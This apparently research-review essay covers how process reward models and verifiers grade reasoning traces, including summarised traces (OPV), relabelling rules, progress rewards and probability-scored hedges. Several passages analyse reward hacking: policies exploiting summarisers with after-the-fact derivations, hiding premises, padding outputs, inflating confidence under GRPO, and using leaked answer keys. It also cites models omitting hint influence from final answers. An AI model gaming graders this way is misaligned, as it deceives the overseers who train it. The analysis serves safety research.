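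Zou and colleagues attribute the results to the difference in style between the traces and the orderly solutions that the PRMs were trained on. Misread corrections could be part of this, but an unfamiliar style could also lower the scores of sound steps. This broader explanation is more likely because the step scores are averaged, and one rejected correction hardly changes the mean of a long trace. The 59,000 traces also answer different questions, so a high average may partly reflect an easy question, and easy questions may be less useful for training the small model.

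Training on data chosen by the team's own PRM, which was itself trained on traces, gave scores of 40.0%, 33.3%, 84.8% and 47.5% on the four tests, as good as or better than training on the human selection. A PRM can therefore pick useful traces from their text. But this PRM's training favoured steps that resemble the final response, so its success isn't evidence that it judges abandoned guesses correctly.

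### How much is reflection worth?

If models seldom gain anything from checking their work, training that discourages checking does little harm. Two studies of where reasoning models get their right answers support this objection.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) examined 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. It marked each point where a trace reached a candidate answer and counted everything after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

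Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the first complete solution in a trace with the later ones, for five models on two benchmarks, and set aside the traces in which both were right. In 0.9% to 7.1% of the remaining traces, later solutions corrected a wrong first solution, and in 13.0% to 21.2% they replaced a right one with a wrong one. By this count, later attempts do more harm than good, whereas Kang and colleagues found a small net gain. The two teams divided up the traces differently, which may explain the conflict. Both found that the first answer matters far more than anything after it.

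Both studies, however, start counting only once the model has an answer. Most of the corrections that a misreading verifier would penalize happen earlier. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model adds up the weight of a small chemical group as 16 + 13 = 31, with a question mark, and soon recalculates it as 16 + 29 = 45. Kang and colleagues would count this correction as part of the first try if it came before the first candidate answer.

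Such local checks outnumber checks of a finished answer in Lee and colleagues' data, and the explicit corrections made during them raised the share of correct statements from 64% to 84%. These corrections may therefore contribute a lot to a good first answer. However, many of them were unnecessary because most of the replaced statements were already correct, and Lee and colleagues did not test how many answers would go wrong if corrections were removed from the traces.

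Jiang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to signal an early error. During the first solution, the model fixed the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, it mostly changed the wording but kept the faulty logic (64.2%) or refused to correct the error (31.1%). Because the prompts pointed to the error, the experiment measured whether the model could repair a mistake, not how often it would detect one unaided.

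Reflection after the first answer may be useful training material even when it doesn't change that answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on sets of traces, each cut off after a different candidate answer, from the first to the sixth. Every set had the same total number of tokens. Training on the sixth set gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the first, although the sixth covered only about half as many questions. Nearly all the gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. The team suggests that repeated reflection shows the model several ways to approach a problem.

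In another of their experiments, raising the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from none to all improved neither accuracy nor the models' ability to repair a wrong answer. So for a model that learns by imitation, it seems to matter little whether a re-check ends in a correction. A grader that filtered out only traces with corrected answers might do little harm, but one that marked down every re-check could lower accuracy by a few points.

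## Summarising the reasoning before grading it

One way to stop a verifier from misreading guesses and corrections is to remove them before it grades anything. A second model, the summariser, rewrites the trace as a short line of argument with only the steps that support the answer, and the verifier grades that text. The 221 trace shows what disappears:

| Step | Sentence | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
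| 1 | "221 looks prime." | No, the model later withdraws it |
| 2 | "It is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11." | No, the answer doesn't need it |
| 3 | "So it may well be prime." | No, the model later withdraws it |
| 4 | "Wait, 13 × 17 = 221." | Yes, without the "Wait" |
| 5 | "So it is not prime." | Yes |

The summary is "13 × 17 = 221, so 221 is not prime." A verifier that takes each sentence literally would stop at the first line of the original trace, but it has no reason to reject this version.

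Besides withdrawn statements, a summary of this kind can leave out standing claims that the answer doesn't depend on, whether they are true or false. It omits step 2, for example, which is true. If a model writes 2⁷ = 126 in a branch that it then drops, the error never reaches the verifier. That is reasonable if the developer wants to know whether the argument holds, but it won't teach the policy to be careful in side calculations.

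### The Outcome-based Process Verifier

Wu and colleagues published the most fully developed version of the idea, the Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV), in December 2025. They sampled 8 to 12 traces per mathematics problem from models in the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen families. They then prompted DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, to rewrite each trace as a sequence of 5 to 15 steps, unless the solution was very brief. The solutions in their benchmark average about seven steps.

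OPV receives the problem and the summarised steps, numbered from zero. It writes an explanation and gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. For the 221 summary, the correct number is −1.

Training it requires people who can find the first wrong step, and their time is expensive. The team therefore sent them mostly the cases on which the current verifier disagreed with itself. The verifier checks each solution N times, and its consistency is

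consistency = (runs that return the most common position) / N

If eight runs return −1, −1, −1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 6, the consistency is 3/8, or 0.375. The team selected solutions with a consistency below 0.25 in the first stage and below 0.5 in the second. These made up 80% of the solutions the experts received. The other 20% were a random sample of high-consistency solutions, which can expose mistakes the verifier makes confidently.

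Three experts judged each solution using a reference solution. The team kept a label only if all three accepted the solution or at least two of them placed an error within a two-step window. Experts were to overlook flaws that two or three sentences could fix. This produced more than 40,000 annotated solutions, of which about 2,200 form a test set called OPV-Bench.

After each round of annotation the team retrained the verifier, starting from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned it on sampled verifications that matched the experts' positions, and also used reinforcement learning with this reward:

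R = −1, if OPV and the experts disagree on whether the solution contains an error

R = λ^|ℓ̂ − ℓ*|, otherwise

Here ℓ̂ is the error position OPV gives, ℓ* is the position the experts give, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ = 0.5 and the error is at step 3, the reward is 1 for an output of 3, 0.5 for 4, 0.125 for 6, and −1 for −1. The partial credit helps the verifier learn from hard solutions, where it seldom finds the exact step.

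### What the results measure

On OPV-Bench, OPV reached an F1 of 83.1 for deciding whether a solution contains an error, and the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview reached 76.3. When the verifiers also had to identify the error's exact position, the scores fell to 74.7 and 67.3. Each verifier took a majority vote over eight runs and had no reference answer.

This lead reflects better training of the verifier and isn't evidence for summarising, because every verifier in the comparison graded the same DeepSeek-V3 summaries. The model that OPV started from scored 75.5 on those summaries, so training added 7.6 points. OPV also learned from labels made under the benchmark's own rules, including the tolerance for small flaws, which the printed prompt for the verifiers doesn't mention. On ProcessBench, which another team labelled, OPV had no such lead. It scored 93.8 without reference answers, and three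 larger models scored between 92.9 and 94.2, although scores this close to the maximum leave little room for any verifier to stand out.

Measuring the benefit of summarising would require one verifier to grade the same solutions in raw and summarised form. Neither the OPV paper nor its appendices contain this test.

The paper's other two headline results don't involve the summariser. One is the estimate that 7.0% of the solutions in a public dataset are flawed. To save money, the team had OPV read the final responses that the models themselves had written, rather than summaries. OPV examined each of the roughly 674,000 mathematics solutions eight times and flagged the 53,700, or 8.0%, in which at least six runs found an error. Experts checked 50 flagged solutions and upheld 44 of the verdicts, or 88%, and 88% of 8.0% is 7.0%. The estimate leaves out flawed solutions in which fewer than six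 runs found an error, so the true share could be higher.

OPV also read final responses when it helped a model solve competition problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 55.2% to 73.3%, but this took 64 sampled solutions per problem and 64 checks of each solution, or 4,096 checks per problem. The solutions then voted on the answer, with each vote weighted by the share of checks the solution passed. A plain majority vote already brought accuracy to about 66.6%, so OPV added 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30. Smaller runs with eight solutions and 16 checks give better evidence that the effect is real, since the weighted vote beat the plain one for all seven policies, by 1.6 to 7.8 points.

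### The first-error rule on a summary

The first-error rule works badly on a raw trace because it counts the correction of an error among the steps the error undermines. A good summary contains no corrections and includes only steps that a later step or the answer needs. A wrong step therefore leaves what follows unsupported, even if the later steps are valid in themselves. Wu and colleagues give this as their reason for looking only for the first error, and it is a good reason when the summary is clean.

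How much a summary could help depends on what kinds of error solutions contain. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three recent models. In 24 of them the answer was right but at least one step was false. The team sorted these by the role of the error:

| Role of the error | Solutions | Would a good summary keep it? |
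|---|---|---|
| Made while exploring, or repaired later | 8 | No |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 | No |
| Numerical or algebraic, but the answer survives it | 7 | Usually |
| In the argument that the answer rests on | 2 | Yes |

A perfect summariser would remove the error from 15 of the 24. This would help, because language models that graded the full solutions without a reference answer flagged about 45% of those 15. The seven numerical slips are harder to classify. Suppose a question asks whether a value is below 14, and the model writes 11.9 instead of 11.8. The calculation belongs in the summary, so a strict first-error rule would fail the solution even though the slip doesn't change its conclusion. OPV tolerates easily fixed flaws, so it may accept such solutions.

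The counts are small. The models also wrote these solutions as numbered steps for a reader, so the solutions probably contain less exploration than a raw trace. In a pilot study, the physicists disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning. A summariser that has to decide which passages were only exploration will presumably misjudge some of them too.

A summary can still contain suppositions, since the summary of a proof by contradiction has to include the false assumption. The verifier still has to recognise it as an assumption. OPV also does not rely on the summary being free of errors. Its instructions allow for steps that a later step corrects, and for solutions in which only one of several approaches is sound.

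### When the summary differs from the trace

A summariser can make a bad argument look good by repairing it. Part of one physics question asked whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, and amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. A summariser that knows some physics might write "the added mass lowers the frequency", and the verifier would accept an argument the model never made.

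OPV's summarising prompt may lead the summariser to make such repairs. It describes the trace as a "standard solution", which suggests that the reasoning is correct. The summariser must also leave no logical gaps and add nothing that isn't in the original, but it can't do both if the trace has a gap. The prompt has no instruction to preserve errors or hedges, or to leave out withdrawn statements, so these choices depend on DeepSeek-V3's judgment.

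Deleting a wrong step can also hide a flaw. Suppose the question is whether 5² + 5 + 41 is prime, and the trace is: "n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. For n = 5 it equals 71. So 71 is prime." The conclusion depends on the first sentence, which is false because n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. A summary that keeps only "for n = 5 the value is 71, which is prime" omits that sentence and contains no false statement. Even leaving out only what the model later replaced isn't quite safe, because in Lee and colleagues' data a few of the replaced statements still contributed to a correct final answer.

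Changing a hedge into a firm claim has the opposite effect and can get sound reasoning rejected. Wu and colleagues print a solution to the problem of minimising

(a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴)(1/a⁴ + 1/b⁴ + 1/c⁴)

for positive numbers with a + b ≤ c. The solution says that the minimum "likely" occurs when a = b, derives 297/8 on that assumption, and at the end considers other values of a and b. If a summariser shortened the opening to "by symmetry, a = b at the minimum", it would turn a fair guess into a bad inference, because symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this.

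In this case, OPV rejected the step even though the hedge was still in the text. It placed the first error at the assumption, although its explanation mentions that the solution checks the assumption later. The solution's real gap is at the end, where the model asserts without proof that other values give a larger result. OPV may have rejected the guess because its instructions include "Guessing without proof is not allowed". So a verifier that reads tidy text can still mistake a guess for a false claim.

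There are few measurements of how often summaries of reasoning go wrong. Of the 50 flagged solutions that Wu and colleagues' experts examined, two were correct but had gaps in their final responses. Checking flagged solutions can reveal only false rejections, because a solution passes if its summary repairs an error. No one appears to have published a count of repaired errors, dropped errors or lost hedges. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the summaries some AI companies display are about a fifth as long as the reasoning behind them, and that one summary contained only remarks on how to format the answer.

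Research on summaries of ordinary documents gives some reason for caution. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries beat those of five models on faithfulness in 68% of comparisons. When the models revised their own summaries, this fell to 64%, but the revision also seemed to remove content that the models judged uncertain. That might be harmless in a news summary, but in a summary of reasoning the uncertain content may be the weak step that the verifier needs to check. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models, including DeepSeek-V3, that silently override a source when they summarise it. Its categories include reasoning that explicitly aims to be faithful followed by an unfaithful summary, so an instruction to be faithful may not be enough.

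### Using the model's own final response

A reasoning model's final response is already something like a summary of its reasoning. Grading this response avoids the extra work of producing a separate summary and the changes a second model might introduce. Wu and colleagues first tried using final responses for their training data, but the responses left out crucial steps and changing the prompt didn't help, so they used DeepSeek-V3 instead. The responses still worked well enough in the AIME test, which the team attributes to the verifier's tolerance for small gaps.

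In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) deleted the thinking from each solution, leaving only the final response, and trained a verifier to judge whether the final answer was correct, with a reward of +1 or −1. A program produced the labels by comparing answers, so they needed no experts. With the same policy as in OPV's AIME test, Heimdall raised accuracy from 54.2% to 70.0%, and to 83.3% with more computing. The last figure is higher than OPV's 73.3%, but the two teams used different selection rules and may have used different amounts of computing. Heimdall also has the narrower task of predicting whether the answer is right, so its score doesn't show that it would catch a right answer with bad reasoning behind it.

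*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing a trace with its final response. Its small verifier takes as input the policy's hidden states at the end of each step, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, rather than the text. Li and Zhu trained the verifier once on the full output and once on only the final response, and measured how well it ranked sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems. The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a right solution ranks above a wrong one to the same problem, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

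| Policy | Verifier reads | Ranking score | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Full output | 0.669 | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Final response | 0.736 | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Full output | 0.672 | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Final response | 0.884 | 87.0% |

The final response gave the better ranking for both policies, though the accuracy of the chosen solutions barely changed. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states in the middle of a trace often represent a wrong hypothesis that the model later revises. If so, this verifier had the same difficulty with guesses as the verifiers that read text. Li and Zhu didn't test this explanation, and a simpler one is that the verifier averages over steps, so a long trace may dilute the useful ones.

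The result also applies only partly to verifiers that read text. When the model writes its final response, it has the whole trace as input, so its hidden states at that point can hold information about the trace that the words of the response don't. Yeadon and colleagues cite Algaba and others (2026), who found that how much summaries and traces improved text readers' predictions of correctness varied a good deal with the strength of the reader and with whether it could see the prompt.

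For selecting training data, scoring only the final responses brought Zou and colleagues a small gain at most.

### The text that is graded and the text that is trained

If a developer uses the verdict on a summary as a reward, the reward depends on the summary, but basic GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token of the full trace. Suppose a trace has 4,000 tokens and its summary draws on 600 of them. The verdict on the summary then determines whether the other 3,400 tokens become more or less likely.

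The method is meant to keep guesses and corrected errors from lowering the policy's reward. But nothing else left out of the summary affects the reward either, just as under a reward that ignores the reasoning. The omitted text could be repetition, nonsense, or a remark that the answer came from a leaked answer key. When the verdict is good, training reinforces the omitted text along with the rest.

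A policy could also learn to exploit the summariser. If the summariser fills gaps, a trace with a gap scores as well as a complete one, so training doesn't reward the policy for doing the missing work. The policy might also learn to end its traces with a polished derivation that the summariser will copy, even if it found the answer by guessing. A policy that writes the graded text itself, as its final response, can also present a guessed answer with a polished derivation. The OPV paper has no evidence for or against any of this, because Wu and colleagues used OPV to check data and choose between answers, and didn't report training a policy on its verdicts.

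The ungraded text may contain things a developer would want to know. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on questions with misleading hints. When a model acknowledged a hint's influence in its thinking, it failed to do so in its final response 55.4% of the time. The figure was above 90% for two of the models, although outputs that were cut short raised it somewhat for one of them.

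A developer could limit the mismatch by linking each step of the summary to the passages it came from and applying the reward only to those passages. Abandoned text would then get an advantage of zero, so training would no longer reinforce it directly. OPV's summaries have no such links, and a summary step that merges several passages would be hard to link this way. The abandoned text would also still go unchecked, and checking it would require a grader that reads the full trace, including the guesses and corrections that the summary was supposed to remove.

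## Grading the full trace without misreading it

A grader that reads the whole trace can check material that a summary leaves out, but it also has to interpret guesses and corrections correctly. A developer can change the labels the grader learns from, restrict grading to the steps the answer depends on, or reward progress towards the answer instead of truth. The grader can also treat a hedge as a stated probability and score that probability. Each change removes some misreadings, but most also give the policy a new way to earn reward it doesn't deserve.

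### Labels that recognise a recovery

Yang and colleagues replaced the first-error rule with two rules for the steps after a mistake. Under *Error Propagation*, a step is wrong if it builds on the mistake and neither corrects it nor starts a new approach. Under *Error Cessation*, a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

The rules settle when an error ends, but they don't settle whether a guess was an error in the first place. The 221 trace shows the difference:

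| Step | First-error rule | New rules, guesses read as claims | New rules, guesses recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "221 looks prime." | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 2. "It is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11." | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3. "So it may well be prime." | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 4. "Wait, 13 × 17 = 221." | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 5. "So it is not prime." | Wrong | Right | Right |

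Step 2 tests the guess and doesn't build on it, so the new rules accept it on either reading. They also accept the correction in steps 4 and 5. The labeller will accept steps 1 and 3 only if they also notice the hedges.

Yang and colleagues put the two rules in the prompt of a reasoning model, which labelled every step. They trained the solution-writing model to mark off meaningful steps, because splitting traces at blank lines breaks up connected thoughts. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the resulting 1.7 million samples reached an F1 of 0.828 on individual steps, compared with 0.768 for Qwen's, the best existing PRM in the comparison. Its precision was 0.850 and its recall was 0.806, so it was less lenient than Qwen's PRM and less harsh than Math-Shepherd's.

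When the new PRM chose among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, 81.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 77.8% for the next best. On AIME 2024 it only tied with Math-Shepherd's PRM, at 26.7%. A PRM that rejects most correct steps can still choose well, because it only has to rank the solutions well.

A second comparison used two PRMs trained on the same solutions, one with the judge's labels and one with labels from Monte Carlo sampling. Choosing from 64 solutions, the PRM trained on the judge's labels picked a correct one 78.6% of the time, and the Monte Carlo PRM 76.0%. For solutions written by a Llama model, the figures were 51.8% and 43.6%. This is good evidence for the judge's labels as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the two rules, because the labelling method changed too.

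These tests measure how well a PRM chooses between finished solutions. Yang and colleagues make that choice using the PRM's score for the last step. If a developer used the same score as a training reward, training could mainly teach the policy to write a convincing ending.

Monte Carlo labels need a different fix, because they mark a wrong step as right whenever a continuation corrects it. Xie and colleagues, who compared such labels with human ones, add a filter before counting the successes. A language model reads each continuation that reached the right answer and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure. For example, if two of eight continuations from a wrong step succeed, both by correcting it, the filter changes the step's hard label from "right" to "wrong".

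With one 7-billion-parameter model writing the continuations, the filter raised the labels' F1 against human judgments from 0.521 to 0.685. A PRM trained on the filtered labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for one trained on the unfiltered labels. A second stage replaces any label that differs too much from the PRM's own score and then retrains the PRM, which raised the score to 57.4. The practical gain was smaller. When the final PRM chose among eight solutions, its accuracy averaged 75.9% across four benchmarks, compared with 75.8% for a plain majority vote.

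The filter may make the labels for guesses less accurate. Without it, Monte Carlo labeling would usually mark "221 looks prime" as acceptable, since the model can still find the factors afterwards. But every continuation that reaches the right answer has to contradict the guess. If the filter treats this as a correction, it counts all those continuations as failures and labels the guess "wrong". The second stage could then reinforce the mistake, because a PRM that has learned to give guesses low scores would overwrite the labels that mark them as acceptable.

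### Comparing steps with the final response

Zou and colleagues trained their own PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM, on traces, and used the final response as a guide to which steps were useful. Each training label combines three scores:

- a_t, the similarity in meaning between step t of the trace and step t of the final response, as measured by a text-encoding model;
- q_t, a quality score from a judge such as GPT-4o, which receives the question, the earlier steps and the final response;
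- c_t, a coherence score, which is high if the step resembles the one before it more than it resembles steps from unrelated traces.

The step's label is a weighted average:

r_t = w_a × a_t + w_q × q_t + w_c × c_t

Each weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the three exponentials, so the highest score counts most. Zou and colleagues added the quality score to protect complex but useful steps that don't resemble the response.

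That protection is only partial. A sensible attempt that the model later abandons might score 0.2 for similarity, 0.8 for quality and 0.1 for coherence, which gives it a label of about 0.47. A step that leads to the answer, with the same quality but 0.8 for similarity and 0.6 for coherence, gets about 0.74. An abandoned branch can score low on similarity because the final response doesn't mention it, and on coherence because its first step changes the subject.

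Similarity is also a poor test of truth. "221 looks prime" closely resembles "221 is not prime", so a false guess about the right subject may score well. A promising attempt with geometry may score badly if the final solution uses algebra.

The second part of the full reward scores the trace's overall strategy rather than its individual sentences. GPT-4o extracts the strategy from the trace and its response, and another model tries to solve the problem with it. The share of attempts that succeed becomes the trace-level label. False guesses in the trace have little effect on this label if the strategy works.

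In reinforcement learning, rewarding the model with the combined PRM score and a check of the final answer worked better than using the answer check alone or substituting Qwen's PRM. For the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 44.2%, compared with 38.3% for the answer check alone and 40.8% with Qwen's PRM. On MATH-500 it was 94.8%, two points higher than with Qwen's PRM. Giving the PRM 80% of the weight worked better than 10%, 30% or 50%. The penalty on abandoned branches evidently didn't prevent learning, though accuracy alone can't show whether the policy explored less.

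### Following the premises of the answer

A grader can ignore abandoned work if it knows which steps the answer depends on. To find them, it starts at the answer and marks the steps the answer depends on directly, then the steps those depend on, and so on until it reaches the question or an assumption. It grades only the marked steps. In the 221 trace, step 5 depends on step 4, and step 4 depends on no earlier step, so the grader checks only those two.

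Marking passages in the trace selects roughly the same steps as the summaries that Wu and colleagues' verifier reads, but the grader sees the model's own words, so no second model can fill a gap or turn a guess into a firm claim. A developer can also apply the reward only to the marked passages.

Tracing premises also lets the grader separate new errors from inherited ones. For example, "so x = 7" is an inherited error if it follows from the mistaken "5x = 6x − 7". A grader that receives each step with its premises can put the whole penalty on the mistaken equation. It can also handle a proof by contradiction this way, because it receives the supposition as a premise with each line that depends on it, even hundreds of steps later.

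The method also works when a guess later becomes a premise. The grader can leave "143 is probably prime" ungraded, but should reject "since 143 is prime" if the answer later relies on it.

Most of the errors in Lee and colleagues' traces were not used to reach an answer, so a grader that followed each answer back through its premises would ignore much of what a step-by-step verifier penalises.

The links are hard to find because a trace seldom states them and automatic labelling often gets them wrong. A program that finds each link with 90% probability, independently of the others, recovers an unbroken chain of ten only 35% of the time. When a link is missing, the grader can miss the steps behind it, including the wrong one, so it often accepts reasoning it should reject.

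A policy could exploit this by hiding its premises. It might write "clearly, n must be even" instead of citing the doubtful calculation that suggested it. The grader can require support for every statement the answer uses, but it will then reject some sound solutions that skip an obvious step. As with summaries, a policy can also guess the answer and write a tidy derivation afterwards.

### Labelling what each step does

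Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, took a different route and kept every step, including the hesitations. Their evaluation prompt for splitting a trace includes the instruction to "preserve hesitation and re-explanations", and it forbids the splitter to merge steps or judge them. A second prompt then gives each step one of five labels:

- *useful*, if it advances the solution;
- *mechanical*, if it only carries out a calculation;
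- *redundant*, if it repeats something already established;
- *reversion*, if it needlessly abandons reasoning that was correct;
- *error*, if it contains a mistake that the model doesn't explicitly correct.

Under these definitions, a grader can read the 221 trace without finding an error. The "Wait" in step 4 isn't a reversion either, because the reasoning it interrupts was leading to the wrong answer.

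The training reward uses the same five labels, but from a different judge and with a stricter definition of an error. In training, locally invalid reasoning counts as an error even if the answer is eventually right, and the description contains no exemption for corrected mistakes. A trace with a wrong answer scores 0. For a right answer, the reward is

Q = U × (1 − 0.05m)(1 − 0.20d)(1 − 0.25v)(1 − 0.40e) / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1))

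where U is the share of useful steps, m, d, v and e are the shares of mechanical, redundant, reversion and error steps, and N is the number of steps. A ten-step solution with eight useful steps and two mechanical ones scores 0.360. If the judge mistakes one useful guess for an error, the score falls to 0.303. Most of that fall comes from the lower share of useful steps, so changing the error penalty would remove little of it.

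Liu and colleagues used two training stages. The first rewarded progress through sub-questions, and the second applied this reward. On one set of training problems, the second stage raised average accuracy only from 65.9% to 66.4%, but it shortened the outputs by 16%. On another set, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.8%. When the same judge gave one score to the whole trace instead of labelling its steps, accuracy on the first set was 64.0% and the outputs were about 25% longer.

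Weak evidence suggests that the policy explored less. Liu and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each AIME problem and counted the problems with at least one right answer. After the second stage, the count stayed at 27 out of 30 for the 2024 problems and fell from 28 to 25 out of 30 for 2025. They interpret this as some loss of variety in exchange for cleaner solutions. Three problems are too few to establish the effect, and the length penalty could have caused it as easily as the labels. Still, one would expect this kind of loss from a reward that marks down repeated checks and changes of direction.

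### Rewarding progress

All the graders so far judge whether a step is sound or useful. A *progress reward* instead measures how much the step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. If V_t is that chance after step t, the reward is

r_t = V_t − V_(t−1)

For the 221 trace, suppose the chance of a right answer starts at 0.90 and goes to 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.99 and 1.00 after the five steps. Rewarding each step by the change in that chance gives −0.02, −0.03, −0.05, +0.19 and +0.01. The penalties for the guesses are small because the model can still recover, and the factorisation gets most of the credit. This method doesn't require deciding whether "221 looks prime" is a claim. A false supposition can even get a positive reward if it starts a proof that the model can finish.

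The soft Monte Carlo label, the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer, directly estimates V_t. It tolerates repairable mistakes, which is a flaw when judging whether a step is correct but an advantage here.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, developed a related method called Conditional Reward Modeling. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that it was still reachable before. The probability that the trace is still on course after step t is

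S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and the reward for the step is the change in the logarithm of S, which simplifies to

r_t = ln(1 − h(t))

The rewards add up to ln S at the end of the trace, so they depend on the model's estimate of whether the final answer is right. For training solutions with right answers, the method pushes every h towards zero, even if the solution contains mistakes. A mistake that the model can repair shouldn't count as fatal, so in principle it doesn't reduce the reward.

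In practice the estimate will sometimes be wrong, and a later correction can't raise S again. Suppose four steps have h values of 0.02, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02, where the second is a mistake and the third corrects it. S goes from 0.98 to 0.69, then to 0.67 and 0.66. Because no factor can exceed 1, a correction can avoid further losses but can't reverse the drop caused by the mistake.

The same property probably explains why Conditional Reward Modeling resisted one form of cheating. No extra step can raise the total reward, so a policy gains nothing by padding its output. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies on an ordinary PRM or on a PRM that ranks steps, the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell, because the policies had begun to write long, repetitive outputs.

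A policy trained this way, with no check of the final answer, scored 77.8% on MATH-500 and 43.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 71.6% and 10.0% for the ordinary PRM. Adding a check of the final answer raised the MATH-500 score to 80.4% but lowered the AIME 2024 score to 33.3%. That drop is a difference of three problems, so the AIME figures are noisy. Phrases such as "let's check" became steadily more frequent during training but hardly increased with the two other PRMs. The reward therefore didn't suppress the language of checking, although counting phrases doesn't measure whether the checks were useful.

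Zhang and colleagues base the reward on a theorem about *potential-based shaping*. Adding the change in some quantity to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because the intermediate values cancel when the changes are summed. But the runs without an answer check had no original reward, so this guarantee didn't apply to them. The policy was maximising the model's estimate of success and could have learned to exploit errors in that estimate.

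*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) measures progress with a reference solution that the policy never receives. The team chose problems that the base model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A judge compares the first part of a trace with the reference and gives it a score s_1 between 0 and 1, then scores the first two parts together, and so on. Its instructions forbid it to fill in missing steps or correct errors. Each part after the first gets the advantage

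A_t = s_t − s_(t−1)

and the first gets s_1 − s_T, where s_T is the score of the whole trace. If the scores are 0.25, 0, 0.75 and 1, the advantages are −0.75, −0.25, +0.75 and +0.25. The wrong turn in the second part is discouraged and the recovery in the third is encouraged, which is what a developer would want.

Xiang and colleagues handle the opening of the trace less well. They subtract s_T so that the opening doesn't dominate the update, but this makes the opening's advantage negative whenever the trace ends better than it began, and more negative the better it ends. Traces often open with a guess, so this formula could discourage guessing even when the grader reads the guess correctly.

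In the published results, however, the policy trained with these rewards checked its work, corrected itself and backtracked more than the base model. It was also a better starting point for later training on final answers than a policy trained by ordinary GRPO or by imitating the reference solutions. One version of the training method gives a single graded score to the whole trace, so some of the benefit may not come from the step-by-step differences.

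Progress rewards have their own drawbacks. Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, and a judge that scores every prefix has to be called once per part. If progress is measured against a reference solution, a valid but unusual approach may look like no progress. Because the reward doesn't depend on whether statements are true, training puts little pressure on a policy to stop making a mistake it reliably catches, so its trace can remain full of statements that would mislead a reader.

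The most serious weakness is that any step that makes the right answer more likely counts as progress, even an illegitimate one. If the policy finds a leaked answer key, its chance of success jumps, and a reward based on that chance goes up too. Comparing with a reference solution gives some protection, because copying the answer doesn't reproduce the argument.

### Scoring a hedge as a probability

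A grader that does want to judge truth can take the hedge at its word. Let p be the probability that the text gives to a statement, and let y be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The score is

1 − (p − y)²

This is one minus the Brier score, a standard measure of weather forecasts. If a statement is true 60% of the time, stating it at 60% earns 0.76 on average. Stating it as certain earns 0.60. For a statement with a true probability of q, the average score is

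1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p = q, so an honest probability does best on average. A small misreading does little damage. If the grader reads "may well be" as 90% when the writer meant 80%, and 80% is right, the average loss from the misreading is 0.01.

Of the ten numbers from 169 to 221 that pass the first five checks in the 221 trace, eight are prime. A model that has made only these checks should therefore say "80% likely to be prime". That answer scores 0.96 for each of the eight primes and 0.36 each for 169 and 221, an average of 0.84. Claiming certainty would score 0.80 on average, and saying 50% would score 0.75.

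Even so, an honest guess that earns 0.84 lowers the average for a trace whose other statements are obvious truths, since each of those earns 1 when stated with certainty. One fix is to subtract 0.75, the score for answering 50%, from each statement's score and add up the results instead of averaging them. An honest statement then contributes (q − 0.5)² on average, which is never negative. But each obvious truth now adds 0.25, so the policy can raise its score by listing trivial facts.

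Less obviously, GRPO can reward overconfidence even when the honest figure has the higher average score. Suppose a group has two traces that differ only in one statement of this kind, which is true 80% of the time. The first trace gives it as 80% likely and the second as 95%. The first has the higher average score, 0.84 against about 0.82. But when the statement is true, the second trace scores slightly higher, and dividing by the standard deviation makes its advantage +1. When the statement is false, the second trace scores much lower, but its advantage is only −1. The overconfident trace therefore gets an average advantage of +0.6.

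The division removes the size of the penalty, which had made honesty the better strategy. GRPO without the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, would preserve that size. Other differences between the traces would weaken the division's effect, but a developer who wants calibrated hedges should still check what the policy learns when combining this score with standard GRPO.

The score also depends on whether each statement is true, which is harder to determine for an intermediate step than for a final answer. Each hedged statement needs a probability too. The policy can state one itself, but if it writes "probably", the grader has to decide what probability the word means.

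### Free hedges and planted errors

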